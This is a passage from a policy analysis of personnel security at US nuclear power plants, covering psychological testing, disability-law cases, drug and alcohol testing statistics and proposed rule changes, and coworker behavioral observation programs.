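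Another set, the validity scales, shows how a person approached the test. Some detect random or contradictory answers. Others detect applicants who deny the small faults that nearly everyone has, which is important when a job depends on the result. *Validation of the Mmpi-2-RF Underreporting Scales in a Firefighter Applicant Population* (Balthrop, 2019) found support for scales of this second kind among firefighter applicants. They can show that someone is hiding problems, but not which ones.

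The publisher sells a scoring report written specifically for nuclear plants. The sample, *Nuclear Power Facility Interpretive Report* (Butcher, 2014), assesses "Arnold G.," a 34-year-old electrical engineer with strong references and an offer from a plant in the Midwest. It compares his answers with those of 225 male applicants for nuclear jobs and 18,365 male job applicants in general. MMPI scores average 50, and psychologists conventionally treat 65 or more as high. Arnold scored above 65 on the Hysteria scale, which reflects denial of problems and physical complaints under stress. According to the report, he also tried to present a virtuous image, so the profile may understate his problems.

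Even so, the report finds no significant personality problem that would count against employing him as a plant operator. A licensee with a threshold of 65 would still have to interview him. The report ends with a warning against judging an applicant by the test alone.

### Whether the scores predict conduct

A test has construct validity if it measures what its makers intended, such as depression, and predictive validity if its scores forecast what people later do. Researchers have studied the MMPI's construct validity extensively, mostly with psychiatric patients, but Frank and colleagues found few studies of predictive validity in nuclear settings. They concluded that no single instrument can measure emotional instability, because it has several independent dimensions, and called for research on how well tests predict behavior in nuclear plants.

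A few years later, a conference paper from the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal utility that operates nuclear plants, explained why such research had not followed. According to *MMPI profiles of troubled employees in relation to nuclear power plant personnel*, a traditional predictive study "is not feasible in security screening" because the events it would try to predict are too infrequent, and because employers turn away many of the people with the worst scores, so nobody learns how they would have behaved. The utility instead compared the scores of employees already in psychological difficulty with the norms for plant workers. That design can show whether the test detects a current problem in this workforce, but not whether it could have predicted the problem at hiring.

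Krug (1981), in *Development of a formal measurement model for security screening*, combined 29 psychological variables into one index for nuclear plants and estimated its reliability at 0.92, where 1 would be perfect. Reliability measures consistency, so an index with a high figure can still be consistently wrong. For the five-year reassessment, the stability of individual scores matters too, and Butcher cites a correlation of 0.65 between Hysteria scores five years apart in a large sample of ordinary people. Scores on that scale move noticeably over five years, though some of the movement is measurement error. An old result is therefore a poor substitute for a new one.

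Research on public safety jobs is more recent. *Associations Between MMPI-3 and Psychosocial History Findings Obtained in Preemployment Evaluations* (2022) tested the newest version of the MMPI on 1,294 police candidates, 190 candidates for correctional officer, 205 for dispatcher and 237 for firefighter. These jobs are more like an armed plant officer's than a pipefitter's. The study compared the candidates' scores with the personal histories they gave in a questionnaire. A link between scores and past problems is useful evidence, but it doesn't show that the scores predict future problems, and a candidate who lies on the test may also lie on the questionnaire.

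According to a user guide from the test's publisher, Pearson, it is an established standard for police psychologists to combine the test with at least one other test, a clinical interview and a review of personal history.

It is therefore reasonable to use testing to detect current mental illness, which the MMPI was built to do. The evidence that it predicts later impairment or misconduct at a nuclear plant is indirect, and no effect size has been established for the nuclear workforce. There appears to be no evidence that it predicts sabotage. Researchers would need a sizable group of saboteurs who took the test before they acted, and no such group exists.

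### Rare events and false alarms

Saboteurs are so rare that even a fairly accurate test would flag mostly people who intend no harm. Suppose that 10,000 people apply for access, 10 of them intend harm, and a test flags 70 percent of those 10 and 10 percent of everyone else. These figures are hypothetical, and the accuracy is generous given the evidence. The test would flag 7 dangerous applicants and pass the other 3. It would also flag 999 people who intend no harm, so only 7 of its 1,006 flags, or about 0.7 percent, would be correct.

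The same test works much better for a common problem. The second row of the table covers a case in which 500 of the 10,000 applicants have a psychological disorder that could affect their work.

| Hypothetical problem | Applicants who have it | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent to cause harm | 10 | 7 | 999 | 0.7% |
| Disorder that could affect work | 500 | 350 | 950 | 27% |

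A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more dangerous applicants. If it flagged 40 percent of the dangerous applicants and 1 percent of the rest, the licensee would have 4 correct flags and about 100 false ones, and 6 of the 10 dangerous applicants would pass.

This arithmetic is a good reason for the rule to have a high score lead to an interview rather than a denial. If scores alone decided access, the licensee in the first example would turn away 999 harmless people to stop seven. An interview takes a psychologist's time but is a small burden on the applicant, and it can show whether a high score comes from a recent bereavement, a bad back, a misread question or a serious disorder.

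Interviews are less useful for preventing sabotage. A psychologist who meets all 1,006 people still has to identify seven who have strong reasons to hide their intentions, and there is no evidence that clinicians can do this. The mandatory interviews for sensitive jobs make more sense as a second chance to find illness, addiction or poor judgment in people whose mistakes could be especially harmful.

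The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Information Notice No. 88-91* (1988) told licensees that some workers had taken psychological tests without supervision or even at home. Employers retested 148 contractor employees, of whom 100 already had unescorted access. At least 49 of those 100 needed a follow-up interview, and two of the 49 then lost their jobs. These workers were not a normal sample, so the interview rate may be unusual. But a test score that crosses the threshold means little by itself, since nearly all of the 49 kept their jobs.

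The notice also described a licensee that had cut its test from 566 questions to 414 and applied a correction factor to the scores. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission reported an error rate of nearly 10 percent, which could easily put people on the wrong side of a threshold. The notice does not name the test, but the original MMPI had 566 items.

### Disability law

The main legal objection is that psychological screening can exclude people because of a diagnosis, regardless of their work record. The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) restricts medical examinations for this reason, and a test designed to reveal mental disorders generally counts as a medical examination. The ADA National Network's *Revisiting Disability-Related-Inquiries and Medical Examinations Under Title I of the ADA* divides the restrictions into three stages. Before a job offer, an employer may not require a medical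 examination. After a conditional offer, an employer may require one if it examines everyone entering the same kind of job. Once the person is at work, an examination must be job-related and consistent with business necessity.

An employer can withdraw a conditional offer because of the results. According to the law firm Parker Poe (2014), however, the employer must be able to show business necessity and that the applicant's medical condition would prevent safe and effective work even with accommodations. The firm describes an applicant named Wetherbee, who was offered a job as a systems engineer at a nuclear plant. At the examination, he disclosed that he had bipolar disorder and had recently declined treatment his doctor recommended, and the company withdrew the offer.

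Wetherbee sued over the use of this information and lost. The Eleventh Circuit held in *Wetherbee v. Southern Nuclear Operating Co* (2014) that only a qualified individual with a disability could bring such a claim, and Wetherbee conceded that he could not prove he had a disability. An applicant who says that a condition barely affects their life has a good argument for getting the job, but may have no claim under this part of the law if the employer disagrees.

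The Third Circuit, the first federal appeals court to consider how the ADA fits with the NRC's rules, also sided with the plant in *McNelis v. Pennsylvania Power & Light Company* (2017). In April 2012, an armed security officer became convinced that listening devices were hidden in his home, including in his children's toy cars. He also had problems with alcohol, and he spent three days in a psychiatric facility. The plant suspended his access and sent him to David Thompson, an outside psychologist who examined workers for about 20 nuclear facilities. Thompson found him unfit for duty pending a report from an alcohol assessment. The company revoked his access and fired him.

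McNelis argued that the company had wrongly regarded him as an alcoholic, mentally ill or a drug user. The Third Circuit replied that federal rules made fitness for duty and unescorted access essential to his job, so without them he was not a "qualified individual" under the ADA. He objected that this would weaken the ADA for nuclear workers. The court called that "a feature—not a bug" of the regulations, because a dangerous trait is just as dangerous when it coincides with a disability. McNelis also offered evidence from his own doctors, but the court refused to second-guess Thompson.

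The result is easy to defend on these facts, since few people would want to arm a man in that condition, but the reasoning is weaker in other cases. The court relied on a Supreme Court decision about a truck driver who failed a federal vision standard, in which it mattered that the employer had not set a requirement "merely of its own devising." A vision standard sets a measurable level of eyesight, whereas Section 73.56 requires an assessment but lists no disqualifying diagnosis or score, so the psychologist and the licensee supply most of the standard themselves. When one psychologist serves 20 plants, a mistaken view of a particular disorder can also affect workers across much of the industry. The Nuclear Energy Institute guideline adds to this risk because neither side may seek a second determination of fitness after a qualified professional working for the licensee has made one.

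An employer outside the nuclear industry, such as a frontier AI developer, has no NRC rule to cite, so it must justify an examination on the facts of the case. It can do this when it has a specific concern about one person. The University of Alabama in Huntsville summarizes a case in which Coca-Cola required an employee to undergo a fitness evaluation. He was cleared to return to work in 2008 and sued, and the Eleventh Circuit ruled for the company in 2013. Without a federal requirement, it would be much harder to justify retesting a whole group of employees every five years when there is no concern about any of them.

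### Privacy

The MMPI contains statements about health, fears, family conflict and strange experiences, and a worker who wants access cannot realistically decline to answer. Under Section 73.56, the licensee needs the worker's signed consent to disclose this information, except to certain people, such as NRC representatives, auditors and company staff who need it for their duties. Outside firms must agree by contract to keep the records confidential.

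These controls limit who sees the answers but do not make it safer for a worker to be candid. Someone with depression may avoid treatment, or hide it, for fear of losing access. That would leave the plant with an untreated employee and a misleading test result.

Workers who lose access can also find it hard to see the test evidence against them, despite their right to request the information behind the decision. Butcher's nuclear report carries a notice that its pages contain trade secrets, which the holder should not release in response to requests under health privacy law. The notice also calls for a protective order before the secrets are disclosed in a lawsuit.

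## Drug, alcohol and fatigue controls

Before the contract pipefitter can enter the plant without an escort, she must also pass a drug and alcohol test. Part 26, the fitness-for-duty rule, governs this test and any later ones, and it limits some workers' hours. Licensees send the NRC each year's test results by the following March, so the public knows much more about how this part of the system performs than about background checks or psychological assessments.

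### When licensees test

The current text of section 26.31, in eCFR's *Drug and alcohol testing*, lists five occasions for a test:

- Pre-access: before the licensee grants access, or restores it after a gap.
- Random: without notice, while the worker holds access.
- For cause: when a worker's behavior or condition suggests substance abuse, or the licensee receives credible information about it.
- Post-event: after a human error that may have contributed to a significant injury, a radiation release or exposure above the legal limits, or a substantial loss of plant safety. Only the person who made the error takes the test.
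- Follow-up: during a plan to check that someone with a past problem stays abstinent.

A worker knows that the pre-access test is coming and can abstain before it. Random tests are meant to prevent this kind of preparation. The licensee runs them at least weekly and collects specimens at unpredictable times, including nights, weekends and holidays. Workers who have just been tested are immediately eligible to be selected again, because otherwise they would know that they wouldn't be tested for the rest of the year.

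The standard test covers marijuana, cocaine, several opioids, amphetamines, PCP and alcohol, but not fentanyl or common sedatives such as Xanax. Licensees may add drugs that are popular locally, but only eight of 71 facilities used an expanded list in 2018, according to draft figures in NRC's slide presentation *Operating Experience in 2018 and Policy Considerations* (2019).

### From the specimen to the sanction

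If the licensee picks the pipefitter for a random test, she gives a breath or saliva sample for alcohol, and a reading of 0.02 percent or more leads to a confirmatory breath test. She breaks the rule with a confirmed level of 0.04 percent at any time, 0.03 percent after an hour at work, or 0.02 percent after two hours. Alcohol levels fall over time, so a low reading well into a shift suggests a higher one at the start. In 2018, the 0.03 and 0.02 percent limits accounted for 42 percent of alcohol violations.

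A person being tested for drugs normally gives a urine specimen inside a private enclosure. The collector checks the specimen's temperature, may divide it between two bottles, and seals it in front of the person. If the person can't produce enough urine within three hours, a physician must determine whether there is a medical reason. If there isn't, the licensee treats the failure as a refusal to be tested.

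A laboratory certified by the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) screens the specimen for drugs and signs of tampering, and runs a confirmatory test if the screen finds a problem. The laboratory has five business days after receiving the specimen to report the results, according to NRC's *Program Updates* (2023). Licensees check the laboratory's accuracy by sending disguised samples with known contents along with the real specimens. In 2022, one laboratory failed to find an opioid in such a sample because a data entry operator had typed the wrong testing code.

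A positive laboratory result counts as a violation only after a physician, called the medical review officer, has considered whether the worker has a legitimate explanation, such as a prescription. The worker can also ask for a second certified laboratory to retest the specimen.

Section 26.75 of the NRC's *Fitness for Duty Programs* sets the minimum sanctions. A worker loses access for at least 14 days after a first confirmed positive test, for at least five years after a second, and permanently after any further violation. Cheating on a test brings a permanent ban on the first offense. The NRC's *Event Notification Report for August 29, 2025* (2025) describes a case of the mildest sanction, in which a licensed employee at the Sequoyah plant in Tennessee tested positive for alcohol and was denied access for 14 days. Even after the 14 days, a worker must go through an evaluation and then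 follow-up testing before regaining access.

Whether a worker can stay on duty while awaiting test results depends on the reason for the test. When a licensee has reason to suspect substance abuse, it must take the worker off duty until the results come back negative, under the rule reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Management actions regarding possible impairment*. After a random test, the worker normally returns to work while awaiting the results.

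### A reactor operator at Watts Bar

On July 17, 2025, a licensed reactor operator at the Watts Bar plant in Tennessee took a random test during a training week. He returned to operating duties two days later. On July 28, nine days after his return, the plant's owner, the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), learned that he had tested positive and revoked his access, according to the NRC's *Event Notification Report for July 28, 2025* (2025).

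The operator's specimen contained 248 nanograms per milliliter of cocaine metabolites, the substances the body makes as it breaks down cocaine. The cutoff is 150. On September 16 he took another test to regain access and failed again, with 197 nanograms per milliliter, according to NRC's *Event Notification Report for September 22, 2025* (2025). TVA asked the NRC to end his operator's license.

He told the NRC that he did not know the cause and that it was probably environmental. The NRC rejected this explanation in its *Notice of Violation, EAI-RII-2026-0002* (2026) because it sets drug test cutoffs high enough to exclude accidental exposure. It found that he had worked under the influence of cocaine from July 19 to July 28.

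That finding depends on the legal definition of "under the influence," which for a licensed operator means a confirmed test result above the cutoff. A specimen from July 17 cannot show whether he was impaired on July 19, let alone on July 28, and cocaine metabolites usually leave the urine within days. The notice describes no mistake at the controls. The case is good evidence that a random test can find drug use in an established employee, and that the result may arrive too late to keep him out of the control room.

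Screening at the plant might have shortened the delay. Part 26 lets licensees run initial urine tests on site and, under some conditions, act on an initial positive for marijuana or cocaine. No licensee does this testing now, because certified laboratories have become faster and on-site facilities are expensive. The NRC proposes to delete the option.

### Who fails, and on which tests

According to the NRC's draft figures, licensees tested 145,798 people in 2018, and 1,185 of them (0.81 percent) tested positive or refused a test. The total adds up the counts for the five kinds of test, so it probably double-counts workers who took more than one test.

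| Kind of test, 2018 | Licensee employees: tests | Violation rate | Contractor/vendor workers: tests | Violation rate | Violations, both groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-access | 8,291 | 0.43% | 72,934 | 1.08% | 827 |
| Random | 34,676 | 0.17% | 22,221 | 0.68% | 210 |
| For cause | 132 | 8.33% | 302 | 21.52% | 76 |
| Post-event | 148 | 0% | 348 | 0.57% | 2 |
| Follow-up | 2,859 | 0.73% | 3,887 | 1.26% | 70 |
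| All | 46,106 | 0.28% | 99,692 | 1.06% | 1,185 |

Contractors taking pre-access tests accounted for 791 of the violations, two-thirds of the total. Much of this is because contractors take more pre-access tests. They move from outage to outage and often need a new one, while a permanent employee may take one at hiring and then only random tests for years. Pre-access tests also come before anyone has been screened out, whereas most permanent staff have already passed one.

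Volume explains only part of the gap. If contractors had taken the five kinds of test in the same proportions as licensee employees, their overall failure rate would still have been about 0.85 percent, three times the employees' 0.28 percent. On random tests alone, contractors failed four times as often. Alcohol accounted for 42 percent of positive results among licensee employees and 15 percent among contractors, who most often tested positive for marijuana.

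For-cause tests had by far the highest failure rate, so suspicion from a supervisor or coworker is some evidence of a violation. But more than four in five of these tests found none. Some of those workers may have been ill or exhausted, or may have taken a drug that isn't on the standard list. Post-event tests found violations at about the same rate as random tests, which gives little reason to think that drugs or alcohol cause many of the errors that lead to post-event testing. This is weak evidence, though, because only two post-event tests were positive.

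Positive test rates have changed only modestly over two decades. On random tests, 0.39 percent of results were positive in 2000 (NRC, *Summary of FFD Program Performance Reports for 2000*) and 0.29 percent in 2005 (NRC, *Summary of FFD Program Performance Reports for 2005*). NRC's *Operating Experience and Status of Regulatory Issues* (2021) lists random-test rates of 0.37 percent for 2018, 0.45 percent for 2019 and a draft figure of 0.49 percent for 2020. The rate for all tests rose only slightly, from 0.81 percent in 2018 to 0.84 percent in 2020.

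For comparison, Carrier Management (2026), an insurance trade publication, reports that 4.3 percent of urine drug tests across the US workforce were positive in 2025. The nuclear rate is much lower even though it also includes alcohol and refusals. That may be because testing deters drug use or because regular users look for work elsewhere, and either effect would benefit the plant.

*Nuclear Plants Reported More Than 1,100 Drug or Alcohol Testing Violations* (Moltzen, 2026), citing an NRC slide presentation, gives the latest total as 1,174 violations in 2025, the most in five years. It is hard to tell from this count whether drug use rose. The number of people tested varies by thousands from year to year, and since November 2023 licensees have had to test for more opioids and use lower cutoffs for cocaine and amphetamines, which would produce more violations even if drug use stayed the same.

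### Cheating

The 2025 total includes 293 people caught trying to cheat. NRC slides show higher counts in 2017 (305) and 2019 (307), although Moltzen calls the 2025 figure a record. The number was 187 in 2014, rose above 300 within two years, and fell to 264 in the draft figures for 2022. These figures leave out people who cheated successfully, so a higher count may partly reflect more alert collectors.

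A worker who tries to cheat on a drug test typically brings in someone else's urine or a synthetic product and substitutes it in the private enclosure. This is easiest when the worker knows the test date in advance. Of the 298 attempts in 2018, 231 took place at pre-access tests, and contractors made 285.

When a collector suspects cheating, the worker must give another specimen under direct observation. In 2018, 68 of the people caught cheating tested positive on an observed specimen, 47 of them for marijuana alone. The laboratory had no specimen to test in at least 60 percent of cheating attempts, so the published figures on which drugs workers use are incomplete.

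Refusing a test also counts as cheating. If refusal brought a lighter penalty than a positive result, anyone who expected to fail would have a reason to refuse. In April 2024 the NRC cited a licensed reactor operator at the FitzPatrick plant in New York for refusing to provide a specimen for a random test.

### The arithmetic of random testing

Licensees must carry out enough random tests each year to equal at least 50 percent of the people in the program. This does not mean that half of them take a test, since some people come up twice and others not at all. If the licensee draws names once a week and *r* is the annual rate, each worker's chance of selection in a given week is *r*/52. The chance of at least one selection in a year is

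1 − (1 − *r*/52)^52

At a rate of 50 percent, this is about 39.5 percent. At 25 percent, which the NRC proposes for most licensee employees, it is about 22.2 percent.

| Period | Chance of at least one test at a 50% rate | At a 25% rate |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 39.5% | 22.2% |
| Two years | 63.4% | 39.4% |
| Five years | 91.9% | 71.4% |

A test finds a drug only while traces of it remain, so a drug user who is selected may still test negative. Suppose a worker uses cocaine once a month and each use is detectable for three days. A test would catch this worker on about one day in ten. The worker's chance of a positive random test within a year would be about 4.8 percent at the current testing rate and 2.4 percent at the proposed one. A daily user's chance of being caught would be close to the chance of being selected.

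Random testing finds habitual users fairly reliably over several years but will usually miss occasional ones, so most of its value against occasional use must come from deterrence. Violation statistics measure deterrence poorly because they don't count workers who decide not to use drugs.

### The proposal to test less often

The 2026 proposed rule would keep the 50 percent testing rate for contractors, licensed reactor operators, security personnel, the staff who run the testing program, and supervisors who direct safety or security work. The rate would fall to 25 percent for other licensee employees. Moltzen reports an estimate of 12,600 fewer tests a year.

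The NRC bases the change on about 35 years of data. It says contractors have tested positive two to three times as often as licensee employees, and that licensee employees rarely cheat on the tests. In random tests, the ratio was about four to one in both 2018 and 2020.

New York State said the NRC had given no substantive analysis to support the cut, and asked for a "comprehensive analysis of the potential impacts" before the agency made it. Moltzen reports that the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers has also criticized the proposed changes. The NRC extended the comment period, according to its *Extension of Comment Period on Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026).

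Licensee employees failed 0.17 percent of random tests in 2018 and 0.23 percent in 2020. At those rates, the direct effect of 12,600 fewer tests would be roughly 21 to 29 fewer violations found each year. That is a small loss compared with the total of 1,174, and the savings may justify it.

The estimate assumes that people would behave the same way under a lower testing rate, and New York wants the NRC to examine that assumption. Employees may have tested positive so rarely because they faced a 50 percent testing rate. If so, their good record is a weak argument for lowering it. The NRC has data to study this more closely, since the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) has already used the 2016–2019 reports to compare violation and cheating rates between sites. The agency could also let some plants reduce their testing rate first, then track their results.

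The choice of jobs is questionable too. Network administrators and the operators who run equipment outside the control room are in the group whose criminal and credit history licensees now recheck every three years. But they would be tested at the lower rate unless they supervise safety or security work. Their mistakes could matter as much as those of some employees who would still be tested at the 50 percent rate.

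The case for saliva testing, which the proposed rule calls oral fluid testing, is stronger. Licensees may now use it only when they must observe the collection directly, but the NRC would allow it for every kind of test. A collector can watch someone give saliva without intruding on their privacy, which makes substitution much harder. This could help a lot, since cheating makes up roughly 25 to 30 percent of drug testing violations each year. But the change is optional, and substitution would be as easy as it is now at any licensee that keeps collecting urine.

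Most drugs remain detectable in saliva for a shorter time than in urine, so saliva tests are better at finding recent use and worse at finding use several days earlier. The shorter detection period does not necessarily mean fewer positives. In the general US workforce, 11.1 percent of saliva tests were positive for marijuana in 2025, compared with 4.4 percent of urine tests, according to Carrier Management. However, the employers that choose saliva tests may have different kinds of workers.

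Other changes would:

- move refresher training on fitness for duty from every year to every two years, in line with the rule for new advanced reactors
- end licensees' annual audits of certified laboratories, which HHS inspects twice a year
- let a clinician assess a worker by video after a for-cause test, if a trained person is in the room and can, for example, smell alcohol
- let the medical review officer report a violation when a worker admits to taking someone else's prescription drug, without first finding clinical signs of abuse

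The prescription change would make the rule stricter. The longer training interval is riskier than the change to laboratory audits, because the training teaches workers to recognize impairment in one another and no outside inspector does that for them. Licensees would still have to train people sooner if problems appeared.

### Work hours

Part 26 limits working hours because even a sober, honest worker can be too tired to work safely. Certain workers may work no more than 16 hours in any 24, 26 hours in any 48, and 72 hours in any seven days, and must have minimum breaks. Part 26 also has rules on days off or average weekly hours to prevent fatigue from building up over several weeks. NRC's *Fitness-for-Duty Programs* explains that the limits apply to people whose fatigue could do the most harm, such as licensed operators, maintenance technicians and security officers. A licensee can waive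 the limits only in narrow circumstances connected with safety or security.

The proposed rule would add an exception for events that force staff to stay at the plant, such as a severe storm or an epidemic. Different limits would then apply, for up to 60 days according to Moltzen. Licensees would also stop sending the NRC annual reports on fatigue. The exception is reasonable, because sending a tired operator home through a hurricane would not help anyone. Ending the reports is harder to justify, because the NRC would lose a routine way to check whether licensees rely on waivers too much.

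### What a failed test says about intent

The NRC also uses drug tests, unlike fatigue rules, as evidence of whether a worker is trustworthy. A confirmed positive shows that a substance was in the worker's body above a set level, but it often does not show that the worker was impaired on the job. This is particularly true of marijuana, which can remain detectable in urine long after its effects wear off. A positive result shows even less about loyalty. Someone who smoked marijuana on a weekend may have no wish to harm the plant, and a saboteur who does not use drugs would pass every test.

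Drug use may still matter to the insider problem, since it can make a worker vulnerable to pressure and shows a willingness to break rules. The testing statistics cannot show how much it matters, because they record substances and refusals but not which workers later cause harm.

Cheating on a drug test is better evidence about a worker's trustworthiness than the drug use it hides, because the worker has tried to deceive the people responsible for plant safety. The sanctions are therefore harsher for cheating. A first positive test for cocaine can lead to a suspension of as little as 14 days, while a first attempt to substitute a specimen brings a permanent ban. Many of the people caught cheating seem to have been hiding marijuana use to get a job. Their dishonesty is a good reason to keep them out, but it does not mean they wanted to damage a reactor.

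## Behavioral observation by coworkers and supervisors

Background checks, psychological tests and drug tests each assess a worker at one point in time. Between these checks, the licensee depends mainly on the worker's colleagues to notice problems. Section 73.56(f) requires every licensee to run a behavioral observation program, in which everyone with unescorted access must watch coworkers for worrying conduct and report it, and is watched in turn. The duty to watch and report also applies to everyone else in the access authorization program, including the reviewing official who judges the reports.

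Observers look for the impairment that Part 26 covers. Under section 73.56, they also look for conduct that could put the public or national security at unreasonable risk, including preparation for radiological sabotage. Recognizing such preparation depends much more on training, because very few people have seen it, whereas most adults know from experience how a drunk or exhausted person behaves.

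### What workers must learn and report

Before the pipefitter first enters without an escort, she must complete training in behavioral observation and pass a comprehensive examination. If she fails, she needs further training and another test. About every 12 months afterward, she must take a refresher course or pass the examination again. According to the eCFR text, a licensee may teach through classroom lectures, video, computer courses or required reading. A worker could meet the yearly requirement by reading a document, which is inexpensive but gives no practice in judging a real situation. The NRC's Inspector General has also criticized the training of observers.

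Part 26 has its own list of what workers must know. NRC's *Best Practices for Behavioral Observation Programs at Operating Power Reactors* (2014) notes that the list covers drugs, impairment and help for employees but not criminal or terrorist behavior. The industry's guideline fills part of the gap with two examples of warning signs: unusual interest in security or operations outside a person's work, and frequent unexplained absence.

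Section 73.56 requires a worker to report any concern about "questionable behavior patterns or activities," without listing specific behaviors or setting a threshold of seriousness. She can report to the reviewing official, her supervisor or another manager named in the site's procedures, so she can go to someone else if her concern is about her supervisor.

The pipefitter must also report her own legal troubles. If the police arrest her for drunk driving on a Saturday, she must promptly tell one of the same people. The duty covers any legal action that could lead to jail or a court order, or that requires her to appear in court, but not minor matters such as parking and speeding tickets. The licensee must explain this duty in writing before it grants access.

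Self-reporting works best with people who want to keep their jobs. Resner's slide presentation for the NRC, *Insider Mitigation Program for U.S. Nuclear Power Plants*, mentions senior reactor operators who faced arrest for carjacking and fled to Venezuela. People in that position have no reason to report themselves to the access office.

When a worker reports an arrest, the reviewing official must evaluate the circumstances and decide on her access the same day. A coworker's report has no such deadline. Whoever receives it must pass it "promptly" to the official, who must then reassess the person, so a vague but serious concern can wait longer than a drunk-driving charge. The difference is understandable, because an arrest comes with a date and a charge, while a coworker's worry may take days to check.

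Supervisors must also review each person with access at least once every 365 days. If a supervisor has not had enough contact with a worker to form a reasonable opinion of her behavior and reliability, the supervisor must interview her. If the review is overdue, the licensee must withdraw the worker's access until someone completes it.

### A report from start to finish

Suppose an instrument technician has worked with the same mechanic for three years. In the past two weeks, the mechanic has started shouting at colleagues over small things. The technician has also twice found him beside the electrical panels of a backup cooling pump, which has nothing to do with his job, and he gave no reason for being there.

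Neither observation means much alone. People become hostile because of illness, debt, grief or a bad manager, and a mechanic may be curious about a pump. But interest in equipment outside his work is one of the few warning signs that official guidance names, and his temper changed suddenly at the same time. The technician has a duty to report this, even if she is unsure and has not investigated. Her report will be most useful if she gives dates, places and his actual words, and leaves out her theory about his motives.

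A coworker who is worried about a mechanic tells her supervisor. The supervisor may believe that the mechanic is only having a bad month, but must still pass the report to the reviewing official. This makes it harder for the supervisor to protect a friend or to keep a skilled worker on the job during an outage. If the mechanic appears drunk, exhausted or otherwise impaired, Part 26 also requires the licensee to immediately stop him from working. The NRC study recommends telling him in private, giving him the reason in writing, informing his union if he has one, and recording what people saw.

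The reviewing official must now reassess the mechanic's access, and can choose what to check. A sensible first step would be to find out whether he had a work order for anything near the pump, and whether anyone has reported him before. In a similar example from the NRC study, a worker found in an area where he has no job to do may have gone to the wrong place, but if he has already turned up in other such areas, he may be gathering information. An official who receives every report can see a pattern that each coworker would miss. The official could then ask for a drug and alcohol test, a psychological evaluation or a new criminal record check.

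If the official has reason to believe the mechanic's trustworthiness is questionable, the official must withdraw or terminate his access while the investigation continues. A temporary withdrawal does not count as a denial, so it should do little lasting damage to a permanent employee who turns out to be harmless. But a contractor on a three-week outage may lose the job anyway, because the work could be over before the official decides.

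The case could end in several ways:

- The mechanic had a legitimate task nearby, and his temper comes from a divorce. The official restores his access, and the company may refer him to its employee assistance program.
- A clinician finds an illness, or a test finds drugs. Part 26 then governs his treatment, any sanction and his return to work.
- He lied about why he was there. The official terminates his access unfavorably, other plants can see the decision, and he may ask for an internal review.
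- Someone has tampered with the pump. The licensee must notify the NRC, and the matter becomes a criminal investigation.

Some cases end without a finding. Resner describes a security officer who was an active member of an outlaw motorcycle gang. After access staff at the plant interviewed the officer about the gang, the officer never came back to work. This removed the possible risk, but nobody learned whether the concern was justified.

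Section 73.56 does not require anyone to tell the technician what happened. The official may inform the mechanic's supervisor if further action is needed, and privacy rules restrict what others can learn. If the mechanic is back at work the next Monday, the technician may conclude that the company ignored her, even if the official checked everything carefully.

### The evidence behind the recommended practices

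The NRC paid Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a government research center, to identify best practices for these programs. The researchers reviewed literature on terrorism, airport screening and campus violence. They then compared ten sets of rules and programs, including those of the NRC, the Departments of Energy and State, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), a university and a state health department. They worked from documents and did not survey plant workers, count reports made or missed, or test whether one kind of training works better than another.

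All ten programs had written procedures, defined roles and some form of training. Since they did not differ on these points, comparing them cannot show that procedures, roles or training make a program more effective. The researchers arrived at 18 recommended practices, many of them general advice such as having a clearly stated purpose. The more specific recommendations include:

- describing the behaviors of concern without setting a number of signs that triggers action
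- relying on several observations by different people over time
- having a second person review a report where practical
- giving managers, supervisors and other workers different levels of training, whereas the industry's guideline trains everyone to the same level
- asking, after a positive drug or alcohol test, why nobody noticed a problem earlier

The last of these would be especially useful, because it would produce the data that the study lacked.

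The researchers sorted the behaviors to watch for into five areas: drugs and alcohol, fatigue, mental and emotional problems, crime, and terrorism. The evidence is strongest for drugs and alcohol. Police forces across the United States use a procedure from Los Angeles that sorts drugs into seven categories by their visible effects. The NRC study refers to research showing that trained officers can identify both the impairment and the type of drug, but it gives no accuracy figures. These officers also carry out a multi-step examination that includes pulse, blood pressure and pupil size, while plant workers have to rely on signs they can notice on the job, such as slurred speech, clumsiness or the smell of alcohol.

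The evidence is very weak for terrorism. A 1999 Library of Congress review, which the researchers quote, found no single terrorist personality and no visible traits by which authorities could identify a terrorist. Other authors propose social isolation and an uncompromising ideology as signs, but the researchers concede that these are hard to use in an observation program. They also reproduce a Los Angeles police list of suspicious activities, which includes joggers who stretch for too long and people who order food and leave before it arrives. Such behavior has little relevance inside a power plant, and most people who do these things are harmless.

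The largest practical test in the NRC study is a TSA program in which more than 2,000 officers watched airport travelers for signs of stress, fear or deception. From May 2004 to August 2008, the program led to about 1,100 arrests, mostly for immigration violations, outstanding warrants, false documents and drugs. In the same program, at least 16 people later linked to six terrorist plots passed through eight of the airports on at least 23 occasions. No one knows whether an officer was watching each time, or whether the travelers did anything unusual. Even so, the arrests are evidence that the officers sometimes found ordinary offenders, not that they could find terrorists. In 2013 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, found that the number of people an officer referred for further checks varied with the officer's length of experience. If full-time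 observers apply the same list of signs differently, plant workers with a yearly refresher course are likely to differ even more.

The researchers are more hopeful about Israeli airport security, which had used behavioral screening for four decades without a hijacking. That record is impressive but hard to attribute to the screening, because the airports also have several other layers of defense.

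The study's main argument has a gap. It concludes that plants need an effective observation program because drug testing will not detect a dedicated adversary who avoids drugs, follows the rules and appears average or better. But coworkers will not detect someone who behaves normally either. Observation can help only when the person does something out of place, which is a good reason to concentrate on actions. Resner lists valves in the wrong position and workers in areas where they have no business, alongside disgruntlement and extremist views. Anyone can check a valve's position, but deciding whether a colleague's opinions are extreme requires a judgment about the person, which observers are much more likely to get wrong.

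The Department of Energy goes further for people with access to nuclear explosives and certain nuclear materials. Its Human Reliability Program combines observation with a government clearance, yearly medical assessments and psychological interviews, and at least one random drug test and one random alcohol test a year. According to the NRC study, this approach is better suited to countering a determined adversary but is more expensive and still does not guarantee reliability.

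### Why workers may not notice or report

Testing data roughly indicate how much observers find. In 2018, random tests found nearly three times as many violations as for-cause tests, which usually begin with someone's suspicion. Many people who failed random tests may have shown no signs at work, but observation clearly can't replace random testing.

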